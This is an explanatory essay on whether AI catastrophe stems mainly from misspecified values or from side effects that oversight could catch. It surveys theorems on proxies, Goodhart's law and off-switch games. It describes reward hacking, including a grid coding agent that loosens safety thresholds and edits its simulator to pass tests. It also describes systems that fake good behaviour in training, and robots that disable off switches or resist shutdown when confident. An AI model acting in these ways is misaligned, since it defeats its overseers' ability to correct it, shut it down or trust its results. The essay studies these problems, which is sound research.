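# Are badly specified values the main source of AI catastrophe, or side effects that human oversight could catch?

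## What the question asks

An AI system can do harm while carrying out exactly the task its designers gave it. The standard example is a robot that carries a box across a room as ordered but knocks over a vase of water in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and explained that the accident is likely because a robot rewarded only for moving the box has no reason to go around the vase.

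An AI system that breaks a vase does little harm, but some researchers expect far more capable systems to make the same kind of mistake with power grids, laboratories or armies. They disagree about what the mistake is and whether people could catch it. Some researchers have recently become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will keep AI under human control, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself is less optimistic.

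### The vase and the vocabulary

*Value specification* is everything that determines what an AI system aims at: written goals, reward signals, training data and human ratings. The robot's only specification is a reward for moving the box. That reward is a *proxy*, a measurable target that developers train or tell a system to pursue in place of what people want. The owner wants the box moved without damage to the room, but the reward depends only on where the box is.

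The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that a system causes while doing its task and that nobody asked for. Side effects need not be bad, and there is no reason to prevent one that everyone likes. But Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a country partly reflects what people prefer, and a disturbance tends to move it away from those preferences.

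The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase. But the robot might then short out a socket or gouge the wall, and a designer probably cannot list every such disruption in advance. Designers could instead use an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, to penalise or flag large changes without naming the vase. A limit on impact and a shutdown switch are both *failsafes*, mechanisms that limit or stop harm when the system's aims or judgment are wrong. People can also check the robot's plan before it moves, which is called *AI-assisted review* when other AI systems help them.

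A robot has *core alignment* if it tries to do what its operators intend and accepts correction, even if it doesn't fully understand their values. Such a robot may still break the vase, perhaps because it has never learned that its owner cares about vases. This willingness to be corrected is called *corrigibility*, a disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut down the system, and to help them do so.

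### Why the two causes overlap

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and they put side effects under "wrong objective function". The same category includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well by defeating the purpose of the task (a cleaning robot switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess). They reason that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment will accept major damage to the rest for a tiny advantage. On this view, every harmful side effect comes from a value left out of the objective, and the designer of a box-moving robot should have asked for something closer to "move the box, within common-sense limits".

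The other description also fits this event, because the owner did want the box moved and the goal was right as far as it went. Few people would say that a delivery driver who backs into a fence has bad values. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) distinguishes two ways a well-meaning assistant can cause such harm. The assistant may know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect, or it may foresee the effect but know too little about the employer's preferences to recognise it as bad. A fuller account of the owner's values would help a robot that foresaw the crash and thought nobody would mind, but not one that misjudged the width of the box.

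It is also hard to deal with side effects without specifying values. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, describes a hypothetical system told to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is fine. If the paint contains self-replicating machines that keep replicating afterwards, the result is a disaster. Both are further consequences of completing the task, and the obvious way to tell them apart is that people accept one and not the other. That distinction depends on values, but "low impact" was attractive because it seemed to avoid having to specify them. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the line can be drawn without relying on values.

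Longer lists of AI risks also have overlapping categories. In *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo list more than two dozen sources, of which misspecified or wrongly learned values are one. Dai warned that some entries are causes or subcategories of others, and Kokotajlo later thought a Venn diagram might suit the material better. Several entries, such as a race between developers that leaves too little time for safety work, are neither bad values nor side effects but can make either worse.

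To decide which source is the main one, we need a rule for assigning harms to causes. A workable test is whether the system would want to stop and repair the harm once told about it. The robot with core alignment would put down the box, deal with the broken glass and ask what else in the room is fragile, because it has learned something new about its owner's values. A robot that pursues only the box reward would have no reason to change course, since broken glass doesn't affect the box's position. In that case the fault is in the robot's goal, and it could break another vase for the same reason.

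In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because he was trying to do "what my employer wants" (the *de dicto* reading), even though the employer did not want the particular thing he was trying to do (the *de re* reading). If told of the mistake, an assistant with that motive would presumably go back for oranges.

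The test is rough. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective alone, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it. To avoid retraining, a system with other aims might claim that it would stop, so the test has to depend on what it would actually do. The test also does not measure the size of the damage, because a system that sincerely regrets releasing a pathogen may be no more able to recall it than one that does not care.

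### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about catastrophic side effects often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that a dangerous side effect will arise, that nobody will catch it in time, and that it will end in catastrophe. *Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future.

The risk of a dangerous side effect depends on the system's environment and how much the system does by itself. Amodei and colleagues thought side effects were much more likely in complex environments. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, while systems that directly control something like an industrial process can cause harm that people may not be able to correct. Their paper is about practical machine learning and deliberately avoids arguing from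 extreme scenarios, so it gives good reason to expect accidents but very little to expect extinction.

Whether human oversight would catch a dangerous side effect is a separate question from how often dangerous plans turn up, and Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about it in the discussion of *Low impact*. Christiano suggested that a system could learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. Even if it could not learn which changes are important, it could learn the easier concept of a big change. If 1% of big changes are important, the system can give every big change a 1% chance of mattering and act with appropriate care. Yudkowsky replied that human attention would run out. Suppose ten checkers can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 40 detailed and 400 quick checks. If the system has noticed the catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th on its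 list of worries, nobody looks at it.

The meaning of "in time" also depends on the setting. In a *low-stakes setting*, a small number of decisions cannot do irreversible harm, so people can correct errors as they appear, and late detection is good enough. Most rooms where a robot might break a vase are low-stakes settings. Where a single action can do irreversible harm, someone has to catch it before it happens.

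An error that people miss at first may still not cause a catastrophe. The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?* expresses doubt that an imperfectly aligned AI would be worse than the misaligned processes that already shape the world. Its largest remaining worry is that the AI might gain power faster than people can correct it, which would make its somewhat wrong values permanent. The essay suggests that even this could be quite a good future, though not the best one. That judgment depends on how wrong the values are, which nobody has measured for systems of this kind.

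With the claims apart, the arithmetic is simple:

P(catastrophe) = P(a dangerous side effect arises) × P(nobody catches it in time, given that it arises) × P(it ends in catastrophe, given that nobody catches it)

For example, someone who puts the three terms at 60%, 10% and 30% (invented figures) arrives at a 1.8% chance of catastrophe. This person can consistently think that a dangerous side effect is more likely than not and that a catastrophe is unlikely.

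The formula needs care when a system acts many times. If 100 of its actions would be dangerous, and reviewers miss each one with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone who relies on review therefore has to say how many dangerous actions there will be and whether the misses are independent, as well as how low the miss rate is. A blind spot shared by all the reviewers would make the misses cluster.

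### What it means to have solved core alignment

Much of the dispute concerns what happens after developers have solved core alignment, so the definition of "core alignment" matters. Christiano uses a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he called this "intent alignment" and contrasted it with a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that wants there to be many paperclips in the long run.

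An aligned system in this sense can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano prefers this narrow definition partly because broader ones include problems he considers much less urgent. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it depends on a judgment about the question in dispute, since people who expect the remaining mistakes to be catastrophic will not agree that they are less urgent.

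Core alignment requires slightly more than trying to do what a person wants, because the system must also accept correction. A system might pursue a person's long-term values by taking control away from them for now, on the grounds that it can then expand faster and protect them better. It would be trying to do what they want, but it would not be corrigible. If it were slightly wrong about their values, they could not correct it.

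In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines a solution by its outcomes. In his view, developers have solved the problem when they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control". By superintelligence he means cognitive ability vastly better than any human expert's across practically all tasks. Loss of control means that AIs seeking power in ways their users and designers did not intend end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

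Solving the problem in this sense does not require that developers can safely go on to build ever more powerful systems, or that safety lasts, even for the next few decades. One developer could solve it while another developer's rogue system was already loose. A solution also does not require what Carlsmith calls "complete alignment", in which AIs fully share the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He traces the demand for this to a picture in which a superintelligence optimises its long-term goals to the extreme, nobody can contain or correct it, and any flaw in those goals drives the future towards something worthless. He does not assume any of that, but he does assume that some of the AIs would willingly help to keep their successors safe and useful, which is a form of corrigibility.

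Carlsmith leaves the system's motives open, so a superintelligence that stays safe partly because people have restricted its options can count as a success, whereas core alignment is about what the system tries to do. By "safety" he means only safety from loss of control, so a system that seeks no power, obeys every instruction and destroys something irreplaceable by mistake has not gone rogue in his sense. Christiano's definition doesn't rule out such mistakes either. If core alignment is solved, the system is on its operators' side and will let them intervene, but its plans may still be harmful, and people may not notice when they are. *Residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe that remains once developers have achieved core alignment and put the failsafes and review in place.

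### The three positions

Some hold that any error in a powerful system's values is enough to cause catastrophe. Others hold that once a system has core alignment, its remaining errors are side effects that failsafes and AI-assisted review can catch. A third group holds that even then, catastrophic side effects are still more likely than not.

Yudkowsky, one of the pessimists, says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would accept a powerful system that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof of safety or for AI that matches human values exactly, but he thinks developers' current techniques are not on course to meet even his looser standard.

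## The case that badly specified values are the main danger

Yudkowsky's pessimism stems partly from his older claim that human value is *fragile*. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever steers it has inherited human morals in detail. Human value has many parts, and losing any one of several of them would be enough to ruin the outcome. A common example is variety. Suppose designers teach an AI system that people value pleasure, beauty and friendship, but forget that people get bored. The system might find the best hour a person can have and repeat it forever. The future would then be close to worthless, even though the system had almost everything right.

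To explain why a system would destroy whatever its designers forgot to mention, the argument from fragility needs a further claim about optimisation. A world that people like uses up land, energy and matter, and most other goals are easier to reach if those resources go elsewhere. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument as Amodei and colleagues about side effects, but in terms of variables. He says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against its objective.

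Human workers also get incomplete instructions, and they rarely behave like this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. Workers fill the gaps by taking into account what their community regards as wrong, even when the contract doesn't mention it. An AI system doesn't do this unless someone builds it to. The paper therefore treats misspecification as a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering, so drafting the reward function more carefully would not remove it.

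### What a missing value costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes this argument precise with a theorem. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The human can change the world only through a robot, and can include only J of the L attributes (J < L) in the robot's proxy objective. The robot then raises this fixed proxy as far as the limits allow.

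Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They comment that this result is unsurprising and may not even be bad.

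Their main theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete proxy is bad. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. In the exact version, the first condition is that for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, which means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. This condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, full optimisation by any method leaves the human with utility of u or less when the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

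Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, if utility and resource use add up across attributes, and if increasing an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

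In a smaller example, ten units of resources are split between goods A and B, and the proxy counts only A. The table shows how much the true value of several splits depends on what people want, under three different assumptions.

| Split (A/B) | Proxy score | A + B | √A + √B | ln A + ln B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9/1 | 9 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99/0.01 | 9.99 | 10 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
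| 10/0 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

How people value the two goods determines whether omitting B from the robot's objective is harmless, harmful or catastrophic. The robot moves everything into A in all three cases. If people treat the goods as interchangeable (A + B), they lose nothing. If true value is √A + √B, they lose 29% of the value they had with 5 of each. If it is ln A + ln B, the loss has no limit, because the logarithm of B falls without end as B approaches zero.

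The robot may also look helpful at first. If the world starts with A at 2 and B at 8, and true value is √A + √B, then true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47 before falling as the robot keeps moving resources into A. Someone who judged the robot by its early results would conclude that the proxy was good.

Some human values probably resemble the logarithm. For example, no quantity of other goods makes up for the loss of breathable air. Others look more like the square root, in that people would get over having fewer kinds of apple. The fragility argument works only if designers leave out something of the first kind and the system reduces it almost to zero. The theorem assumes the relentless optimiser and takes the shape of the values as given, so it can't show that either condition holds for real systems. It proves that the harm eventually comes but not when, so there could be any amount of warning.

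### Whether small errors matter

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that every gap between a description of human values and the values themselves is fatal. She points out that the standard examples leave out some value entirely, and that they assume a system which takes over quickly and keeps its values forever. She expects modern systems, which learn from data, to make a different kind of error. A person describing a face in words may forget that faces have nostrils, while a machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face usually still looks very much like a face.

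The A/B example partly supports her. Suppose that the proxy includes B but gives it half its correct weight. A robot that maximises √A + ½√B chooses an 8/2 split, and true value drops by only 5%, from 4.47 to 4.24. The loss is also small in the logarithmic case. A robot that maximises ln A + ½ ln B chooses a split of about 6.7/3.3, and true value falls from 3.22 to 3.10, whereas leaving B out would have made it fall without limit.

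But remembering B is not always enough. The proxy A + ½B uses the same weights, and its maximum is 10/0, since a unit of resources always scores more as A than as B. The designer knew that people want both goods and roughly how much, but wrongly assumed that each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. If people's values are in fact logarithmic, the result is as bad as forgetting B.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, replied to this debate that "is value fragile?" is an incomplete question. He argues that fragility measures how much worse the outcome gets when something disturbs the aims that steer the future, so the answer depends on the disturbance. Halving the weight on B, dropping B and straightening the curve all disturb the same human values, with very different results.

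The danger also depends on what happens after the error. A system that searches for the highest possible score will do more damage with a flawed goal than one that settles for a fairly good plan, and a system that asks permission before doing anything irreversible leaves people able to correct it. Turner thinks people often talk past each other because they imagine different situations. Someone who pictures a single powerful maximiser taking over suddenly will give the opposite answer to someone who pictures many limited systems in a society that manages them well, even if they agree completely about human values.

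The best defence of fragility at this point is that nobody knows which errors training produces. Outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and outcomes that seem different may be close together. Image classifiers give some reason for concern. When researchers search without other constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of a classifier, they tend to get noise and odd repeating patterns instead of a recognisable object. A learned concept of a face can therefore be accurate for nearly all the faces a system encounters, yet give its highest score to something that isn't a face, and an optimiser would look for whatever scores highest. These searches keep the classifier fixed, though, and a system that kept learning might correct its concept.

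### What the theorem's authors recommend

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within the same model, and don't conclude that designers must write down every value. One remedy is to stop the robot from affecting any attribute outside its proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the list of those attributes is long and unknown.

The other is to let the human change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible robot, which might destroy an enormous amount of B for a tiny gain in A before anyone could react. In that case the best policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. So they assume the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it may take resources from B to make more A but doesn't destroy them pointlessly.

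With an efficient robot, the human can name whichever attributes currently matter most and update the list as the world changes. For instance, with 2 units of A and 8 of B, an extra unit of A is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of B, so the human asks for more A. At 5 units of each, the two are worth the same, and the human stops the robot. The proxy was always incomplete, but it did no harm because the robot never pursued it for too long.

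The guarantee depends on the robot changing the world slowly enough for people to react and not interfering when they adjust the proxy. With both remedies in place, the process reaches the best possible state, provided the human chooses the attributes well at each step. People who believe values are fragile can cite the paper for the danger of incomplete values, but it also proves that incomplete values can be safe when people can correct them.

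### How much a designer would have to specify

If nobody can correct the goal later, the designer has to get it right at the start. Anyone who notices that the proxy omits B can add it, so the theorem doesn't settle whether people could avoid the disaster with a little more effort. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to answer that question by estimating how much information a safe goal would have to contain.

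*Consequentialist* objectives reward an AI system for outcomes, whatever actions produced them, whereas a system trained to imitate humans is scored on the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They are dangerous for the same reason, since the system may find a method that nobody would have approved.

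The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a policy is chosen with no information about the world or human preferences. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The best expected result of such a policy is the *contemporary value*, which is roughly how things stood before anyone deployed the AI. In the second, a system understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot told to maximise the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected result of such a system is the *primordial value*. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two.

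This definition explains why they think the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot can do little good or harm. A robot with an almost arbitrary goal becomes dangerous only when it is good at achieving that goal.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must carry about people's true preferences:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent would bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the primordial value, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The 1/p factor is there because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to list enough alternatives that at least one will be available.

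Suppose, using invented figures, that true value runs up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising a random goal is worth about 0.001, and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with modern training data.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total. They imagine an AI coding agent and define an outcome as the full record of its future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that no designer could supply enough information depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all possible outcomes. They make that plausible but do not measure how rare safe outcomes are.

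The theorem also depends on strong conditions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximises it fully. Preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. Most importantly, the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences, however, are correlated. Someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will dislike most others, and machine learning works by exploiting such regularities.

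Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the required information may still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. They leave richer forms of generalisation to later work. Grace's example of the face applies here, because a system that learns the general pattern of human preferences needs far less information than one that has to be told about each case.

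Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The grid now appears more reliable than ever but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. As with the box-moving robot, designers could fix this fault once they saw it, but could not list all the others in advance.

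They conclude that with a fixed consequentialist objective, avoiding catastrophe requires limits on capability. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". It applies when designers keep the agent's behavior close to an uninformed policy and give the proxy only a weak influence over it. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy with some strength of influence does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop training early.

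A restrained system also does less good. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. They also note that companies often train a system and then deploy it without further learning, and that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise any objective in use. Their theorem covers such a system only if it behaves as though it were optimising one.

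### How bad is catastrophic?

The same researchers later gave up this definition of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain that a definition based on an optimiser with an unrelated goal depends on what such an optimiser would actually achieve, which is not obvious. A theorem about the danger of bad goals should not assume that danger in its definitions.

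Their replacement uses two other reference points. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is very simple to describe and has no connection to human preferences. Performance V is then "η-catastrophic", for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 0, the agent has done no better than leaving things alone. At η = 1, it has destroyed everything that made the world better than a random arrangement. The robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline, but its η is close to zero. In the A/B example, if the baseline is 4.47 and a world unrelated to anyone's wishes is worth 0, the fall to 3.16 is about 0.29-catastrophic.

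Marklund and colleagues use the building game Minecraft to show that orthogonal value is disastrous in the ordinary sense. Players may spend years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each holding any of 440 kinds of block. Filling the cells at random would destroy the city and almost certainly put nothing desirable in its place. The random world would still be far better than the worst possible one, which for a designer with a spider phobia would be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

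Theorists use "catastrophe" for different things, which matters when comparing their results. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, come closer than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to the situation Grace describes. They model researchers who train an agent until it nearly agrees with human values and then let it optimise the world. In one of their three settings, the agent responds to every attribute that people care about. They define full catastrophe as the worst possible performance. Marklund and colleagues object to that standard because it describes what a capable and malicious agent would do, whereas people usually fear an agent that does harm as a byproduct. Their own scale measures how much the agent has undone, and a high score need not mean extinction or permanent loss of control. The scale also doesn't measure how likely any of these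 outcomes is.

### From a bad proxy to loss of control

None of these models explains why people would let a harmful system keep running. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) offers an explanation that starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The argument begins with two gaps between what developers want and what the system does. First, the objective that developers write or learn from human ratings is only a proxy for what they want. Second, the trained model does not satisfy that proxy exactly, because the model has limited capacity, its training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The system can therefore behave in ways its developers did not intend even if they specified the objective well.

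Whether these gaps become dangerous depends on how large the errors can get. A proxy score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the highest scorers are good, and selecting for the score keeps working. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scorers score high mainly because of error. Further selection then becomes useless or, in the severe form called "strong Goodhart", makes the true result worse, in some cases without limit.

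The severe form, in which selection does worse than a random choice, requires the largest errors to coincide with the worst results. If errors were unrelated to quality, even large ones would leave the highest scorers at least as good, on average, as a random choice. The largest errors and worst results do coincide for the grid agent, because loosening the safety thresholds both improves its score and increases the danger.

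Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the gap between proxy and goal can widen in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They can't show that it holds, because the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular families of probability distributions, and nobody can measure the relevant distribution for human goals without first writing those goals down. Maier and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should limit optimisation, by stopping training early or restricting model size, since they can't tell in advance where it turns harmful.

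The last step, to loss of control, also depends on *instrumental convergence*, the premise that many different goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and avoids modification. If that holds for advanced AI, strong optimisation will favour systems that resist human control, and a misspecified goal becomes permanent. Maier and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on this premise, which some philosophers dispute. Because a system that resists correction lacks core alignment, the argument is a reason to expect core alignment to be hard to achieve. It gives much less reason to fear a system that has incomplete values but lets people change them.

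### A correct specification and a wrong goal

Better specification would not remove the danger entirely. In *goal misgeneralisation*, developers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else. Suppose the designers of the box-moving robot penalise every broken vase, and every vase in the training rooms stands on a table. The robot could earn a perfect score by learning to keep away from tables. It would then knock over a vase placed on the floor, even though the reward was correct.

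Maier and colleagues describe a real case of the same type. An image classifier trained to recognise insects failed on unusual backgrounds because it had learned to associate foliage with insects. They explain that any finite set of examples fits many rules, most of which differ from the intended one somewhere outside the examples. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules, and "avoid tables" may be simpler than "avoid vases". More data eliminates some of the wrong rules, but Maier and colleagues expect some inputs to keep causing such failures however large models and data sets become.

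Whether this counts against the claim that value specification is the main danger depends on how broadly "specification" is defined. If it includes training data, then training the robot only in rooms with no vases on the floor specified the aim badly. Maier and colleagues similarly treat the limits of the training sample as a second source of misspecification. But a faulty reward and limited training data call for different work. An engineer who checked this robot's reward line by line would find no mistake, and a fuller list of human values would not help. The engineer would have to vary the rooms, or look inside the robot to see what it had learned.

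Misgeneralisation also weakens Grace's reassurance that learned values will be nearly right. As long as a system simply does what it has learned, training keeps its goal close enough to the intended one to score well on the examples. But a system that understands it is being trained, and wants to avoid being changed, could score well with any goal, however far from human values.

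## The case that oversight can correct what remains

Only a system that wants to keep people from changing it has a reason to fake good behaviour in training, and a system with core alignment has no such motive. Supporters of oversight start from this premise. They accept that the system's understanding of human values will be incomplete, but argue that people can fill the gaps as they appear.

On this argument, a system that wants correction reports its own mistakes, and most mistakes are reversible, so even a late report helps. Developers use each correction to train the next system, which makes fewer mistakes of that kind and helps people find the ones that remain. The box-moving robot would tell its owner about the broken vase, the owner would replace the vase, and the next robot would go around vases and ask about the lamp. The process fails if a mistake is irreversible, or if neither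 the system nor its operators can recognise it as a mistake.

### Why a system would let people switch it off

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it's off. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) blames the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes *assistance games*, in which the machine has to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't know. It treats what people do and say, including their commands, as evidence about those preferences. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine learns that its plan was probably bad.

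Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know what it is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

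- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Deferring to a person who errs one time in ten: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

Deferring to a person is valuable to the robot because the person tends to stop the action when it would do harm. If a coin toss decided instead, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

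Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is almost sure which. With a fallible human, the robot's confidence matters much more, as the same example shows:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs one time in ten |
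|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

Above about 94.7% confidence, the robot expects to do better by bypassing the fallible person. The paper gives a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × (the human's average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

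Responsiveness here means how much more likely the human is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's value and when the human's decisions follow that value more closely. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine would deny competent adults an off switch too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is only partly rational.

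Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that has no idea what people want cannot choose useful actions to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot more incentive to defer but eventually reduced its value to the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more possible actions.

### When the system becomes confident

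A system that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that expects to know more later also has a reason to avoid shutdown now. If the robot in the example could disable its switch and find out for itself whether the action was good before deciding, it would expect to gain 6, compared with 4.6 from deferring to a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision.

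*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might ask people, but no answer they gave would save them from the plan.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that losing deference does no harm if the system has learned the right values. They argue that the paperclip plan goes wrong because the AI gave no initial probability to the possibility that people don't want paperclips. If it had, it could have learned that they don't, and a more capable system should make fewer such mistakes. But a system judges what counts as a mistake partly by the assumptions its designers gave it, so greater intelligence may not correct those assumptions. Many researchers want corrigibility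 because they expect to get some of those assumptions wrong.

Another reply is that less may be lost by shutting a system down than the objection implies. Afterward, people would probably restart an improved version, so the system would be deferring to humans with better AI rather than to humans working alone. This gives the system more reason to accept shutdown, provided it agrees that the new version is better.

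*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey (CIRL is an earlier name for assistance games). In its example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than all the other games can add to it.

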